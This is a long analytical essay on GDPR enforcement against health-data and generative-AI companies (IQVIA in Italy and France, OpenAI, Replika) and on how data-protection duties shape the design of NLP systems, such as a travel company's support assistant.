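The other columns made patients much easier to identify. A million patients shared among 800 doctors is 1,250 for each doctor, and sorting those by sex and year of birth gives groups of about seven. If an outsider can identify the practice from the location data and knows two unrelated facts about a patient, each true of one person in ten, there is about a 94% chance that none of the other six people in the group shares both. Most adults with a few years of medical history would therefore be unique, and an acquaintance could recognise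 them.

The Garante applied the three tests from the 2014 opinion on anonymisation. According to Hennis, data that fails any one of them is pseudonymised. That is stricter than the EDPB's draft, which allows further analysis when data fails a test. The difference probably didn't matter here, because the Garante also found that patients could be re-identified by reasonable means, which is the legal test. Whether IQVIA had ever wanted to identify anyone didn't matter either.

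### Names in the free text

Doctors had typed identifying details into the free-text fields of their software. The add-on did not filter these fields, and IQVIA had not checked what it extracted, so the "anonymous" database contained names, tax codes, addresses and contact details. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, reports that about 3,370 patients were affected, with health information as well for about 3,080 of them.

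That is one patient in 300, which might be a good rate for a redaction tool, but it still exposed thousands of people. Under the EDPB's draft, those records would bring the whole dataset under the GDPR. IQVIA's claim could therefore have failed because of the free text, even without the patient code.

Thirty hours of reading would also very likely have revealed the problem. At two minutes per patient, that is enough time to read the free text of 900 patients chosen at random, which would have given about a 95% chance of finding at least one name or tax code. Finding none would not have proved the database clean.

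IQVIA had itself reported a personal data breach, and the Garante merged that case with its investigation. Neither the press release nor the EDPB's summary describes the incident. It may have involved the names in the free text, since a company that believes all its data are anonymous has little reason to report a breach, but this is a guess. The EDPB's list of articles involved does not include Articles 33 or 34, which suggests that the Garante did not fault the way IQVIA reported the breach.

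### Who was the controller?

IQVIA described itself as a technological, financial and operational partner in a project led by the doctors' society, SIMG. If that had been right, the doctors or SIMG would have been responsible for collecting the data, and IQVIA would only have received coded records at the end.

The Garante looked at who had made the decisions. According to Hennis, IQVIA had chosen the add-on and paid the firm behind the doctors' software. IQVIA owned the database and used it for its own commercial studies, and another company in the group had done the two risk assessments at IQVIA's request. The Garante concluded that IQVIA was a controller from the moment the data left each doctor's computer.

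Using the risk assessments as evidence of control is uncomfortable, because it could discourage other companies from commissioning them. But the other evidence would probably have been enough without them. A company that pays for the processing, specifies what data goes into it and sells the results can hardly claim to be uninvolved.

This finding also dealt with IQVIA's best legal argument, which relied on the CJEU's *SRB* judgment. In that case, coded comments could be anonymous for Deloitte but not for the agency that had collected them. IQVIA's position was closer to the agency's because its own tool read the records inside the doctors' software, where patients were named. IQVIA therefore could not rely on how little was visible in the data after it left that software.

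This may be the most far-reaching part of the decision for NLP developers. Suppose a company supplies hospitals with a tool that strips names from doctors' letters and sends the rest to the company's servers to train a model. On the Garante's reasoning, the company is a controller of the original letters and needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to process them, even if its servers never receive a name. A university that receives a file someone else prepared for their own purposes is in a much better position.

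### The order

Because the data were personal, the rest of the GDPR applied. IQVIA had no adequate legal basis, had not properly informed patients, had set no retention period, had done no impact assessment, and had inadequate security.

If IQVIA wants to continue, it has 120 days, until late January 2027, to comply. It must find a legal basis, inform the patients, carry out an impact assessment and appoint the doctors as its processors. Alternatively, the doctors must anonymise the records themselves, independently and under safeguards that the Garante specified.

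Informing patients and anonymising their data would both be difficult. IQVIA does not have most patients' names, so only their doctors can inform them, and some patients in records from 2001 will have moved or died. To anonymise the data, the doctors would have to break the link between a patient's records over time or make the records much less precise. That link made the data personal, but it also made the database useful for studying medicines. The database was called Longitudinal Patient Data because it followed people over the years, and customers were paying for that feature.

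From March 2029, the European Health Data Space, a separate EU regulation, will let researchers and companies apply for permits to study health records inside secure computer systems. It looks like a better fit for this kind of work because it treats the records as personal data and controls who sees them.

On the day the Garante announced the fine, IQVIA reserved the right to appeal, as Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reported. Italian law also lets a company close the case by complying with the order and paying half the fine within the time allowed for an appeal. For IQVIA, that would have meant paying €3.5 million.

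Even the full fine was small under the EDPB's method for calculating fines. The parent company's turnover exceeds $15 billion, so the maximum fine for the group is above €500 million, and the starting amount for an infringement of high seriousness would be over €100 million. The Garante counted in IQVIA's favour that doctors had stopped sending data and that the company had cooperated, although ordinary cooperation is neutral under the EDPB's guidelines. Those two factors cannot explain a gap of that size. The Garante may have thought a larger fine disproportionate for a subsidiary of this kind. In the same fortnight, the EDPB announced that the Garante had fined the telephone company Wind Tre €16.7 million, mainly for unlawful telemarketing.

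### The same company in France

On 26 May 2026, four months before the Italian decision, France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) describes two databases, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors. They covered tens of millions of people. As in Italy, every patient had a permanent code.

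France requires the CNIL's authorisation for a health database of this kind. IQVIA's French company applied for it and received it, in 2018 for the pharmacies and in 2021 for the doctors. It raised the question of anonymity only during the penalty proceedings, after the *SRB* judgment. The group had therefore treated very similar records as personal data in France and as anonymous in Italy.

The CNIL rejected the *SRB* argument on the facts, finding that the codes, the depth of the data and the possibility of combining them with public information made the risk of identification too high. The Garante decided that IQVIA was more than a recipient, but the CNIL didn't need to decide that. Two authorities have now refused to apply *SRB* to detailed patient histories, for partly different reasons, so the argument is less likely to succeed elsewhere unless a court overrules them.

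The French fine was for breaking the conditions of the authorisations. Nobody regularly analysed the access logs, and users could get into the doctors' database without a second proof of identity. None of the four pharmacies that inspectors visited told customers that their data went to IQVIA. The pharmacies' software passed on data even when customers had refused. IQVIA has since fixed the security problems, but it faces a penalty of €10,000 a day if it does not correct the information it gives patients and its procedure for objections within six months.

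### The OpenAI fine

The Garante's case against OpenAI began with the bug of 20 March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. The fine of €15 million followed on 2 November 2024. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by an Italian law firm, lists the infringements that the Garante had found:

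- OpenAI had not reported the breach of 20 March (Article 33).
- It had trained its models without a legal basis (Articles 5 and 6).
- Its privacy policy was inadequate (Articles 5, 12 and 13).
- It had no system for checking users' ages (Articles 24 and 25).
- It had not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier (Article 83).

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

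OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the entire decision on the first ground alone, because the Garante was no longer the right authority to issue it. The judges did not examine whether OpenAI had needed to report the breach or had a legal basis for training, so the judgment does not decide either question.

### One company, one lead authority

Under the one-stop-shop rule, when a company processes data across borders, the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment leads the investigation. That authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision. In 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission had proposed only to stop Meta's transfers to the United States, but the EDPB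 told it to impose a fine as well, which came to €1.2 billion.

A company with no EU establishment gets no lead authority, and any national authority may act against it. That was OpenAI's position when the bug occurred, and it changed while the Garante was working:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | The bug exposes ChatGPT users' data |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
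| January 2024 | The Garante opens penalty proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI |
| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the decision |

The Garante knew about the change and split the case. It sent Ireland the documents on ongoing infringements and kept responsibility for those that had ended before 15 February 2024, arguing that the rules in force at the time of an infringement should determine which authority punishes it.

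The court rejected this. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a company that creates a main establishment during an investigation benefits from the one-stop-shop, and any pending case moves to the new lead authority. The Garante read the opinion as covering only continuing infringements, because it describes the problem as arising "mainly" with them. The court took "mainly" to mean that other infringements were included too. The judges also thought it illogical to make jurisdiction depend on the type of infringement, because an authority would have to examine the merits before it knew whether it could hear the case. The law had also stayed the same during the proceedings, and the only change was that OpenAI had acquired an Irish establishment.

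A national authority can keep a case that affects only people in its own country, take urgent provisional measures, or act if the lead authority declines to, but none of these exceptions applied. Other authorities looking into the same conduct had already passed their files to Ireland. The court still split the legal costs because the question was new.

The court's reading seems better because under the Garante's, the Italian and Irish regulators would each have judged part of the same training. It could let a company change its regulator in the middle of an investigation by opening an office, but an authority keeps its case if it issues its final decision first. In the roughly ten months between ChatGPT's withdrawal from Italy and the recognition of the Irish subsidiary, the Garante got only as far as opening penalty proceedings.

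ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up the allegations. If it does, OpenAI could face a large fine despite its victory, because the maximum depends on turnover in the year before the new decision. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $13 billion in 2025, 4% of which is $520 million, and it has grown a lot since.

The Garante's page for the decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante privacy, 2024), now carries only a notice that it has "temporarily removed" the text because of the judgment. The wording suggests the decision could be reinstated, but the Garante would first have to win in the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, where the only available appeal in such cases is heard.

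Cross-border investigations may become quicker. An EU regulation adopted in November 2025, which applies from April 2027, gives lead authorities about 15 months to propose a decision, with an extension for complex cases. Under that deadline, the DPC would already have proposed a decision on the events of March 2023.

### Replika and Character.AI

OpenAI is one of several makers of generative AI, meaning software that produces text or images, to be fined under the GDPR, though some commentators have called its fine the only one. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In July 2026 Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, received a fine of €158,000.

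The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, mainly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It later found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, that its privacy policy was deficient, and that it had no means of checking users' ages although it said it excluded minors. At the same time, it opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

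These are mostly familiar failings. An authority can judge a privacy notice or an age check without knowing anything about the model's weights. The legal basis for training is harder to judge, and it was the most important allegation against OpenAI for other developers. That decision has been annulled, so no large fine now addresses the question. The two remaining fines add up to less than IQVIA's in Italy.

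### Changing products without fines

Regulators have more often changed AI products by asking questions, or by threatening to go to court:

| Company | What the regulator did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Garante ordered a stop in March 2023 | ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks, with a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to training and an age question |
| Google | The DPC asked for information before the EU launch of the chatbot Bard in June 2023 | Google delayed the launch by about a month and added information and controls for users |
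| Meta | The DPC asked it in June 2024 not to train on Europeans' public posts | Meta waited eleven months, then started with a simpler objection form, longer notice, and filters on training data and outputs |
| X | The DPC applied to the Irish High Court in August 2024 | X agreed within days to stop using certain European posts to train its chatbot Grok |

The DPC has particular influence here because many American companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland and need its goodwill for their next product. The British ICO prefers similar methods. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap over its chatbot My AI, and it dropped the case in May 2024 after Snap had done a proper risk assessment. In October 2026 it obtained commitments from developers of AI models. A commitment is weaker than an order because breaking it is not in itself an infringement, so the ICO would still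 have to prove that the developer had broken the law.

### Is enforcement weak?

The critics have a good case on fines. The only large fine over training a language model stood for 16 months before a court annulled it for reasons unrelated to training. IQVIA's Italian database operated under the GDPR for about seven years before anyone inspected it, and the fine was around 1% of the possible maximum. For a company that expects that outcome, collecting the data first and arguing later is a reasonable business decision.

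Counting fines is the wrong way to judge enforcement. In the ChatGPT case, the order changed the product within a month, while the fine came 19 months after the order and is now void. Early intervention is more valuable for language models than for most software, because an objection form offered before training keeps a person's posts out of the weights, and they cannot be reliably removed afterwards. Meta's eleven-month delay before training did more for people who objected than a fine in 2027 would have done.

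I think this reply is right about large companies that announce their products.

Regulators have less influence over data processing that companies do not announce. A company that considers its data anonymous does not write an impact assessment or ask a regulator for advice, and it has no launch date that a regulator could delay. IQVIA's Italian database was in that position for years.

The CNIL had examined both French database projects in advance and set conditions, but IQVIA still broke them. The data its software transmitted included that of customers who had refused. Approval in advance does little if nobody later checks what the software transmits. The CNIL handled 539 applications for health authorisations in 2025 alone, and it cannot visit every applicant afterwards.

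Other companies also learn less from private agreements than from published decisions. Outsiders cannot see what a regulator asked for and did not get, and no court reviews whether it asked for enough. X's promise covered posts from about three months and did not settle whether the training in general was legal, so the DPC had to open a formal inquiry into Grok in April 2025. A published decision can affect companies that were not party to it, even if the fine is tiny. For example, after Thin was fined €15,000, a much larger competitor stopped receiving records from 800 doctors.

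That example suggests the reasoning in a decision can matter more than the size of the fine, at least for companies whose business depends on partners. The doctors had their own duties to their patients and good reason to worry. The reasoning had less effect on IQVIA itself, which kept using the records it already had. Only an order addressed to the company, with a deadline, dealt with those records.

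Supervision and penalties also depend on each other. X gave way within days because the DPC had already gone to court, and Meta had received the record fine a year before it agreed to wait. Companies would probably answer a regulator's questions more slowly if it never fined anyone.

Both kinds of enforcement depend on someone noticing a problem. For the French databases, the television programme *Cash Investigation* prompted complaints, which led to inspections. For the Italian add-ons, a family doctor noticed the problem.

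## How legal duties change the design of text-processing systems

Most companies never face an investigation, so the GDPR affects them mainly through decisions that their developers make before anything has gone wrong. Several of its rules favour one technical choice over another:

| Legal rule | Design choice it favours |
|---|---|
| No duty to warn people about a leak of data that outsiders cannot read (Article 34) | Encrypting stored messages and keeping the key elsewhere |
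| Contracts with processors, and responsibility for what they do (Article 28) | Running the model on the company's own machines, or limiting by contract what the provider may keep |
| Safeguards for transfers outside the EU (Articles 44–49) | Hosting in the EU |
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | Removing details before text reaches the model |
| Storage limitation (Article 5) | Separate logs, each with its own deletion date |
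| Ban on using health data without an exception (Article 9) | Searching for health details before training |
| Rights of access and erasure (Articles 15 and 17) | Keeping personal details in a searchable database and out of the model's weights |
| Right to object (Article 21) | An objection form that opens before training starts |
| Limits on automated decisions (Article 22) | An employee who decides disputed claims |
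| Reporting a breach within 72 hours (Article 33) | Access records and a rehearsed incident plan |

### Article 25 and impact assessments

Article 25 of the GDPR creates a general duty called data protection by design and by default. Controllers must build safeguards into a system when they decide how it will work, and maintain them while it runs. By default, the system may process only the personal data needed for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and how many people can see them. How much controllers must do depends on the available technology, the cost and the risk.

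The duty applies to the controller, not the software maker. If a vendor sells the travel company a chatbot that keeps every conversation by default, the travel company infringes Article 25 if it leaves that setting unchanged. The GDPR's preamble only encourages software makers to consider data protection. Article 25 therefore affects vendors mostly through customers who ask about retention before they buy, and a small customer has little leverage over a large model provider.

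In an impact assessment under Article 35, a company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks to people and list its countermeasures. European regulators use nine warning signs and generally expect an assessment if two apply. The travel company's assistant shows at least four: health details, children's data, large scale and new technology. If the risk stays high despite the countermeasures, the company must consult its data protection authority, which has eight weeks to answer and can take six more. A company with a launch date therefore has a good reason to get its risk rating below "high", either by changing the system or by rating the risk leniently.

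Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a report that the EDPB commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, assesses a similar system, a chatbot that uses customers' purchase records to answer their questions. She rates the probability of eight risks, including a data breach, unlimited storage and an unlawful transfer, by averaging seven scores on a scale from 1 to 4. All the averages fall between 2.0 and 2.3, which counts as low probability. However, the severity of all eight is "significant", because the highest score on certain criteria decides it, so each is rated a high risk overall. After encryption, filters, access controls and deletion rules, severity drops by one level and the risk becomes medium, which she still considers unacceptable. On her scale, it would become low only if the average probability also fell to 1.5 or severity fell by another level.

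The scores are invented for illustration, and eight very different risks get the same rating, so a developer cannot use it to decide which to fix first. The limits her fictional company sets are more useful because developers can test a system against them. The risk of re-identification must stay below 1%, membership inference must succeed less than 1% of the time, and datasets may contain at most 5% errors. Even these limits are loose for a large company. If 1% means one customer in a hundred, the re-identification limit would allow 850 of the travel company's 85,000 customers to be identifiable.

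### Legitimate interests

A company that wants to train on text without asking for consent usually relies on legitimate interests. It must then have a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for that interest, and pass a balancing test. For example, a travel company that wants to train its assistant on old refund messages would have to meet all three conditions if it relied on this basis.

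Establishing a legitimate interest is easier than meeting the rest of the test. The interest must be lawful, real and precisely defined, and the EDPB has already accepted the development of a conversational agent as a legitimate interest, as Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) notes.

Necessity is harder to show. Processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well. An assistant can learn how customers ask for refunds without seeing their names or their children's diagnoses. The company may not need all the messages either. Its developers could train one version on 20,000 messages and another on 200,000, then compare the answers. If both versions answer equally well, the other 180,000 messages are unnecessary.

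Three facts count against the company in the balancing test. Jana Nováková wrote to get her money back, her son never wrote at all, and his details are hard to remove from a trained model. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the company can improve its position with safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR requires. Securing the archive is already required, so it does not help. Letting customers opt out before training without giving a reason does help, because Article 21 normally lets a controller ask for a reason.

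### The draft guidelines on web scraping

The company might also want posts from public travel forums. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private companies that automatically copy web pages to train generative models, or that obtain a collection copied by someone else. They do not cover a company's own customer records, although the same three conditions apply to those. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of the year.

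The EDPB considers consent unworkable for web scraping at this scale. Posting on an open page does not mean agreeing to AI training. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) reports that the best time to leave out unnecessary personal data is before the crawler, the program that fetches the pages, starts.

The travel company would therefore first write down what it wants, for example Czech posts since 2022 from five named forums. A crawler that follows every link soon collects pages that nobody at the company has looked at. The company can also filter out whole categories, such as bank transactions and location data. After collection, it can use pattern rules to catch phone and social security numbers. These rules take little computation, but they miss most names, as the tests on hospital notes showed.

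The EDPB wants developers to avoid scraping some sites altogether, such as platforms used mainly by minors. A forum for parents of children with cancer would presumably be another. The EDPB also wants developers to skip sites whose operators clearly oppose scraping, for instance through a CAPTCHA or robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should not access.

These signals also matter in the balancing test, because they affect what users can expect. Users can reasonably expect third parties to use their posts for AI if the platform is freely accessible, allows scraping and tells them about it, but not if it blocks crawlers and promises not to allow AI training.

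Synthetic text, which a program writes to resemble real text, can replace some of the real posts, but it may still contain personal data. If the travel company has a model imitate real refund requests, the company is processing the real ones, and the imitations may copy a rare detail such as a choir trip. The company could instead have the model write requests from a general description, such as "a parent cancels a coach tour", but the results will probably be tidier than what customers send.

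The EDPB recommends deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. Each later step makes more copies, so if a company waits until training to remove personal details, its backups and labellers will already hold the originals, and a leak will do more damage. But if it removes the details on collection and keeps no originals, it can't correct the tool's mistakes later, such as by running a better tool next year to recover a place name that the old one wrongly deleted. One compromise is to encrypt the originals, keep them for a few weeks while employees check samples, and then delete them.

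The developer must also tell people what it is doing, unless telling them individually is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In two EDPB examples described by PPC Land, a developer does not have to trace the writers of twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers, but does have to write to 5,000 people if it uses two years of their discussions with names and email addresses attached. Even a developer that need not contact anyone has to publish a privacy policy. Reed Smith adds that the policy should list the scraped sources as completely as possible, ideally as searchable domain names with collection dates, so that forum members can check whether their forum is included.

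Health data and other special categories are the hardest problem, because a crawler has to fetch a page before it can detect what the page contains. IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* reports that Le Grand, an EDPB official, conceded that complete certainty is "quite difficult". The EDPB draws on a 2019 CJEU judgment that applied the ban in Article 9 to search engines only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". By analogy, collecting a little sensitive data by accident need not be unlawful if the developer filters before collection, deletes what it finds afterwards, tests whether the model reveals such data, and monitors the answers once the model is in use.

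### Objections from both sides

Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that whoever scrapes data may not know what they have collected and that it is hard to remove from a trained model, but argues that the requirements do not always take this into account. For example, developers must delete sensitive data on request. They can remove it from the stored dataset, but once a model has been trained on it, they can only filter the model's output. The EDPB's answer is to put most of the effort in before training, which is sensible but doesn't help someone who discovers the problem later.

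The American privacy group EPIC thinks the draft is too lenient and wants the EDPB to state that scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal. It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape first and look for buyers later. The GDPR still applies to these brokers, and a developer who buys their data is responsible for its own use of it, which narrows the gap. But the developer cannot go back and take the steps that the broker should have taken before collecting the data, and EPIC is right that those steps are the most effective.

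Zyte, which sells scraping services, warns in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that the EDPB's draft guidelines could settle the legal effect of robots.txt in Europe while the question is still open in copyright law. Zyte has a commercial interest, but robots.txt is an odd tool for protecting privacy, because the site's owner writes it, often to save bandwidth or protect a business, and forum members have no say in it. The EDPB partly allows for this by treating the file as evidence of opposition but not treating its absence as consent.

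A developer that also serves the United Kingdom has a second set of expectations to meet, which the British regulator published on 8 October 2026. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, they broadly match the EDPB's but differ on documentation and special-category data.

### The Omnibus clause on AI training

The Digital Omnibus, still a proposal, would add rules on AI training to the GDPR. Under Article 88bis of the Council's text, companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Sensitive data could remain in training data only if it was left there incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties, as Cornelißen explains.

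In noyb's *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group reads the clause as a presumption that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, even for decades-old chats and for people who were never its customers. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most because they hold the most data.

Cornelißen instead thinks the balancing test survives, because it is part of the legal basis to which the new article refers. If so, the travel company still has to justify using its customers' messages, and could fail. Under a presumption, it could start training and deal with objections as they arrived. If the final text leaves this unclear, the CJEU will probably have to decide.

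The group also argues that the clause's safeguards, such as the right to object, already exist. That is true when AI training relies on legitimate interests. However, Article 21 does not let people object to processing that a contract requires, and the Council's text would extend the right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Jana could then object to an AI system handling her refund.

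Business groups such as Svenskt Näringsliv object that the Council kept the current definition of personal data. Part of the Commission's idea survives in a new Article 25a. Like the *SRB* judgment, it lets pseudonymised data count as non-personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in them. A developer could then buy pseudonymised chat logs more easily, provided nobody is recognisable from the text itself.

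The exception for residual sensitive data, like the EDPB's search-engine analogy, fits the travel company badly. A general web crawler may collect a diagnosis by accident, but a company that collects refund requests should expect them to mention illness, which is among the most common reasons for cancelling a trip.

### One support assistant, from prompt to deletion

Suppose the travel company launches its assistant, and Jana asks it whether the refund for the choir trip has gone through. She adds that her son is back in hospital in Brno.

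The best place to remove personal details is the company's own server, before the message goes to a model. The server looks up the booking, replaces Jana's name with a code, cuts the sentence about the hospital, and puts her name back into the finished answer. The filter has to suit the task. If it deletes every place name, the assistant cannot tell another customer when the coach to Brno leaves. Barberá also recommends limiting what customers can enter and warning them not to share sensitive information. A form with a field for the booking number and a list of topics may work better than a filter, because many customers then have no reason to mention an illness.

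A company can run the model on its own machines or use one hosted by a provider. A local model sends no text to outside parties, so the company needs no processor contract or transfer safeguards for that step, but it has to secure and update the machines itself. With a hosted model, the company has to settle in the contract whether the provider trains on messages and whether it stores them, for how long and in which country. Barberá lists unintended logging and weak retention rules at the provider among the main risks. Either way, the company can face enforcement if it fails to assess a model that others trained, as Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026) points out.

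After the answer, several records of the conversation remain. Keeping them in one log forces the company to keep everything for as long as the longest purpose requires, so it separates them:

| Record | Contents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Jana's message and the answer | 30 days after the request closes |
| Refund record | name, booking, amount | as long as tax law requires |
| Error log | time, length and error code, without text | 90 days |
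| Access log | which employee or program opened which record | one year |
| Quality sample | 200 chats a month, without names or health details | three months |

These retention periods are only examples, since the GDPR sets none. In 2021 the CNIL recommended keeping access logs for six months to a year. Backups keep data longer. If the company overwrites them every 35 days, Jana's chat can remain in them for up to 65 days after her request closes, so the privacy notice should say 65 days, not 30.

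The assistant also needs facts about customers, such as their bookings. The company can keep these in a retrieval store instead of training the model on them. A retrieval store is a collection of passages that the software searches for each question, adding the relevant ones to the prompt. This makes erasure much easier, because deleting a passage from the store takes seconds, while removing it from the model's weights may require retraining. The store usually holds each passage as both text and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning for the search. The company has to delete both, and can check by asking the assistant about the deleted facts.

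The search also has to control access by returning only passages about the customer who is logged in. Telling the model to keep other customers' details secret is much weaker protection, because a clever prompt may get round the instruction. Barberá suggests limiting the store to approved sources that somebody has checked for sensitive content, and masking queries that go to outside search services.

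To answer an erasure request for the boy, staff must be able to search the text as well as customer numbers, because other people's messages mention him too. Barberá warns that data may survive in logs, backups and third-party systems after a deletion. The company must also tell the provider and any other recipients of the data about the erasure, unless this takes disproportionate effort, so it needs a list of recipients.

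The same list is the core of an incident plan. Within 72 hours the company has to know which stores exist, who can close them, how many people they describe and who may file the report, including at weekends. It can prepare the sampling procedure and a draft notice in advance, and agree with the provider on a time limit for reporting leaks, such as 24 hours. If the Council's version of the Omnibus became law, companies would instead report to a national entry point that also takes cybersecurity incidents, whereas the Commission proposed one for the whole EU.

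### Where the duties collide

Barberá recommends that a company minimise its logs of calls to the model but still log enough to detect problems. Both are legal duties. The usual compromise is to record events without their contents. From such a log, the company could tell that an assistant had answered a stranger, for example, but not whether it had disclosed someone's chemotherapy.

Keeping the full text briefly, encrypted under a separate key, helps only if the company notices a breach in time. If an intruder starts questioning the assistant on 1 March and the company discovers this on 15 April, a 30-day log goes back only to 16 March. The company can't tell what the intruder learned in the first 15 days, so it may have to warn every customer. A one-year log would show which customers to warn, but would also be the most valuable thing for the next intruder to steal. Faster detection makes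 a short retention period workable.

Removing personal attributes conflicts with testing for bias. If the company deletes names and nationalities from its chats, it cannot check whether the assistant refuses refunds more often to customers from Czechia's sizeable Vietnamese minority. Keeping data on ethnic origin for the test would require an Article 9 exception, and the GDPR has none for bias testing. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed such use for high-risk systems under strict conditions, but a travel assistant is not one.

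The company can instead test the assistant with invented data. It sends 500 refund requests twice, changing only the names, and compares the answers. This needs no real person's data, but it detects only the differences that somebody thought to test. It also misses clues that remain in real messages after names are removed, as in the police reports from which a model could still guess race.

De-identification can also make data less accurate. If a filter replaces both "Jana", the mother's name, and "our son" with the same placeholder, the assistant may attribute the son's cancer to his mother. Numbered placeholders avoid this mistake, but they preserve more of the family's story, which makes the family easier to recognise.

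A court can order a company to keep text that privacy law would require it to delete. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers in the case feared that people who had used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles would delete their chats, and with them the evidence. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected that this broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

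European law does not clearly settle this conflict. Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure if it needs the data for legal claims. However, the "legal obligation" basis covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so a company keeping Europeans' chats for an American court would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in obeying that court. Under Article 48, a foreign court order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though the GDPR's other grounds for a transfer may still apply.

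The order exempted customers of OpenAI's programming interface who had a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI stored none of their messages. Business customers who relied on automatic deletion after 30 days found that a court they had never dealt with could suspend it. For the travel company, a contract under which the provider stores nothing therefore protects better than a promise to delete, and a local model keeps the chats out of the provider's hands altogether. The company's own records could still become evidence in a lawsuit involving the company.

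### How firms changed their use of data

The best measurement of how companies responded to the GDPR covers their storage and computing. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) compares EU firms with similar American firms in the same industry before and after the GDPR, using a large cloud provider's records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. Changes that affected both groups, such as the general growth of cloud computing, cancel out.

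Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 25.7% less data and used 15.4% less computing than a comparison with American firms predicts. Their storage could still have grown. For example, if American firms went from 100 to 200 gigabytes, EU firms starting at 100 would have reached about 149. EU firms also stored about 12% less data per unit of computing.

The researchers estimated the cost by calculating how much the price of data would have had to rise to produce the same change. The average increase was 22%, with 28% for software firms, 20% for services and 15% for manufacturers, and it was smaller for larger firms. Firms could not easily replace the missing data with more computing, but data are a small part of their spending, so production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6%. Across the EU firms in the industries studied, that comes to €18.1 billion a year, about sixteen times total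 GDPR fines in 2025. The figures cover different years and one is a model's estimate, but the size of the gap suggests that companies spent much more on changing how they handle data than on fines.

Demirer and colleagues checked whether EU firms might instead have moved data to a rival cloud or back to their own machines. The results were similar when they excluded firms that use several clouds, and also among start-ups, which tend to rely on the cloud alone. One of the four researchers works at Microsoft, a cloud provider, though the finding that costs barely rose is not an obvious argument against regulation.

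The study is only indirect evidence about NLP systems. It ends in 2021, before chatbots became common, and leaves out multinational firms, which include the developers of most large models. It also measures data in gigabytes, and text takes up very little space. The travel company's 200,000 messages would fill about 200 megabytes, so it could delete them all without a visible effect on its storage. The study cannot show whether firms gave up useful data or old files that nobody needed, and the researchers do not estimate the value of the privacy gained.

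Other reviewed research found less investment in technology ventures, fewer new apps and less use of online tracking tools after the GDPR. Another study found no short-term effect on connections between internet networks.

### AI features that came late to Europe

The evidence on AI products consists mostly of announcements. Google's delay of Bard and Meta's delay of training both followed questions from the DPC, so the connection to data protection is well documented. Other cases are less clear:

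| Company | What happened in Europe | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the EU in 2024 and released them in spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta | Announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
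| LinkedIn | Left European members out when it began training AI on members' posts in 2024, and included them from November 2025 | Legitimate interests, with a setting to opt out |

Apple blamed a law other than European privacy law for its delay, though the delay is often attributed to privacy law. Meta named no specific rule, and it was in dispute with regulators over its training data at the time. Companies also have reasons to blame regulation for a delay when the product is unfinished, untranslated or expensive to run, particularly while lobbying to change the rules. These announcements can't show what would have happened without the GDPR, because there is no comparison group like the American firms in the cloud study.

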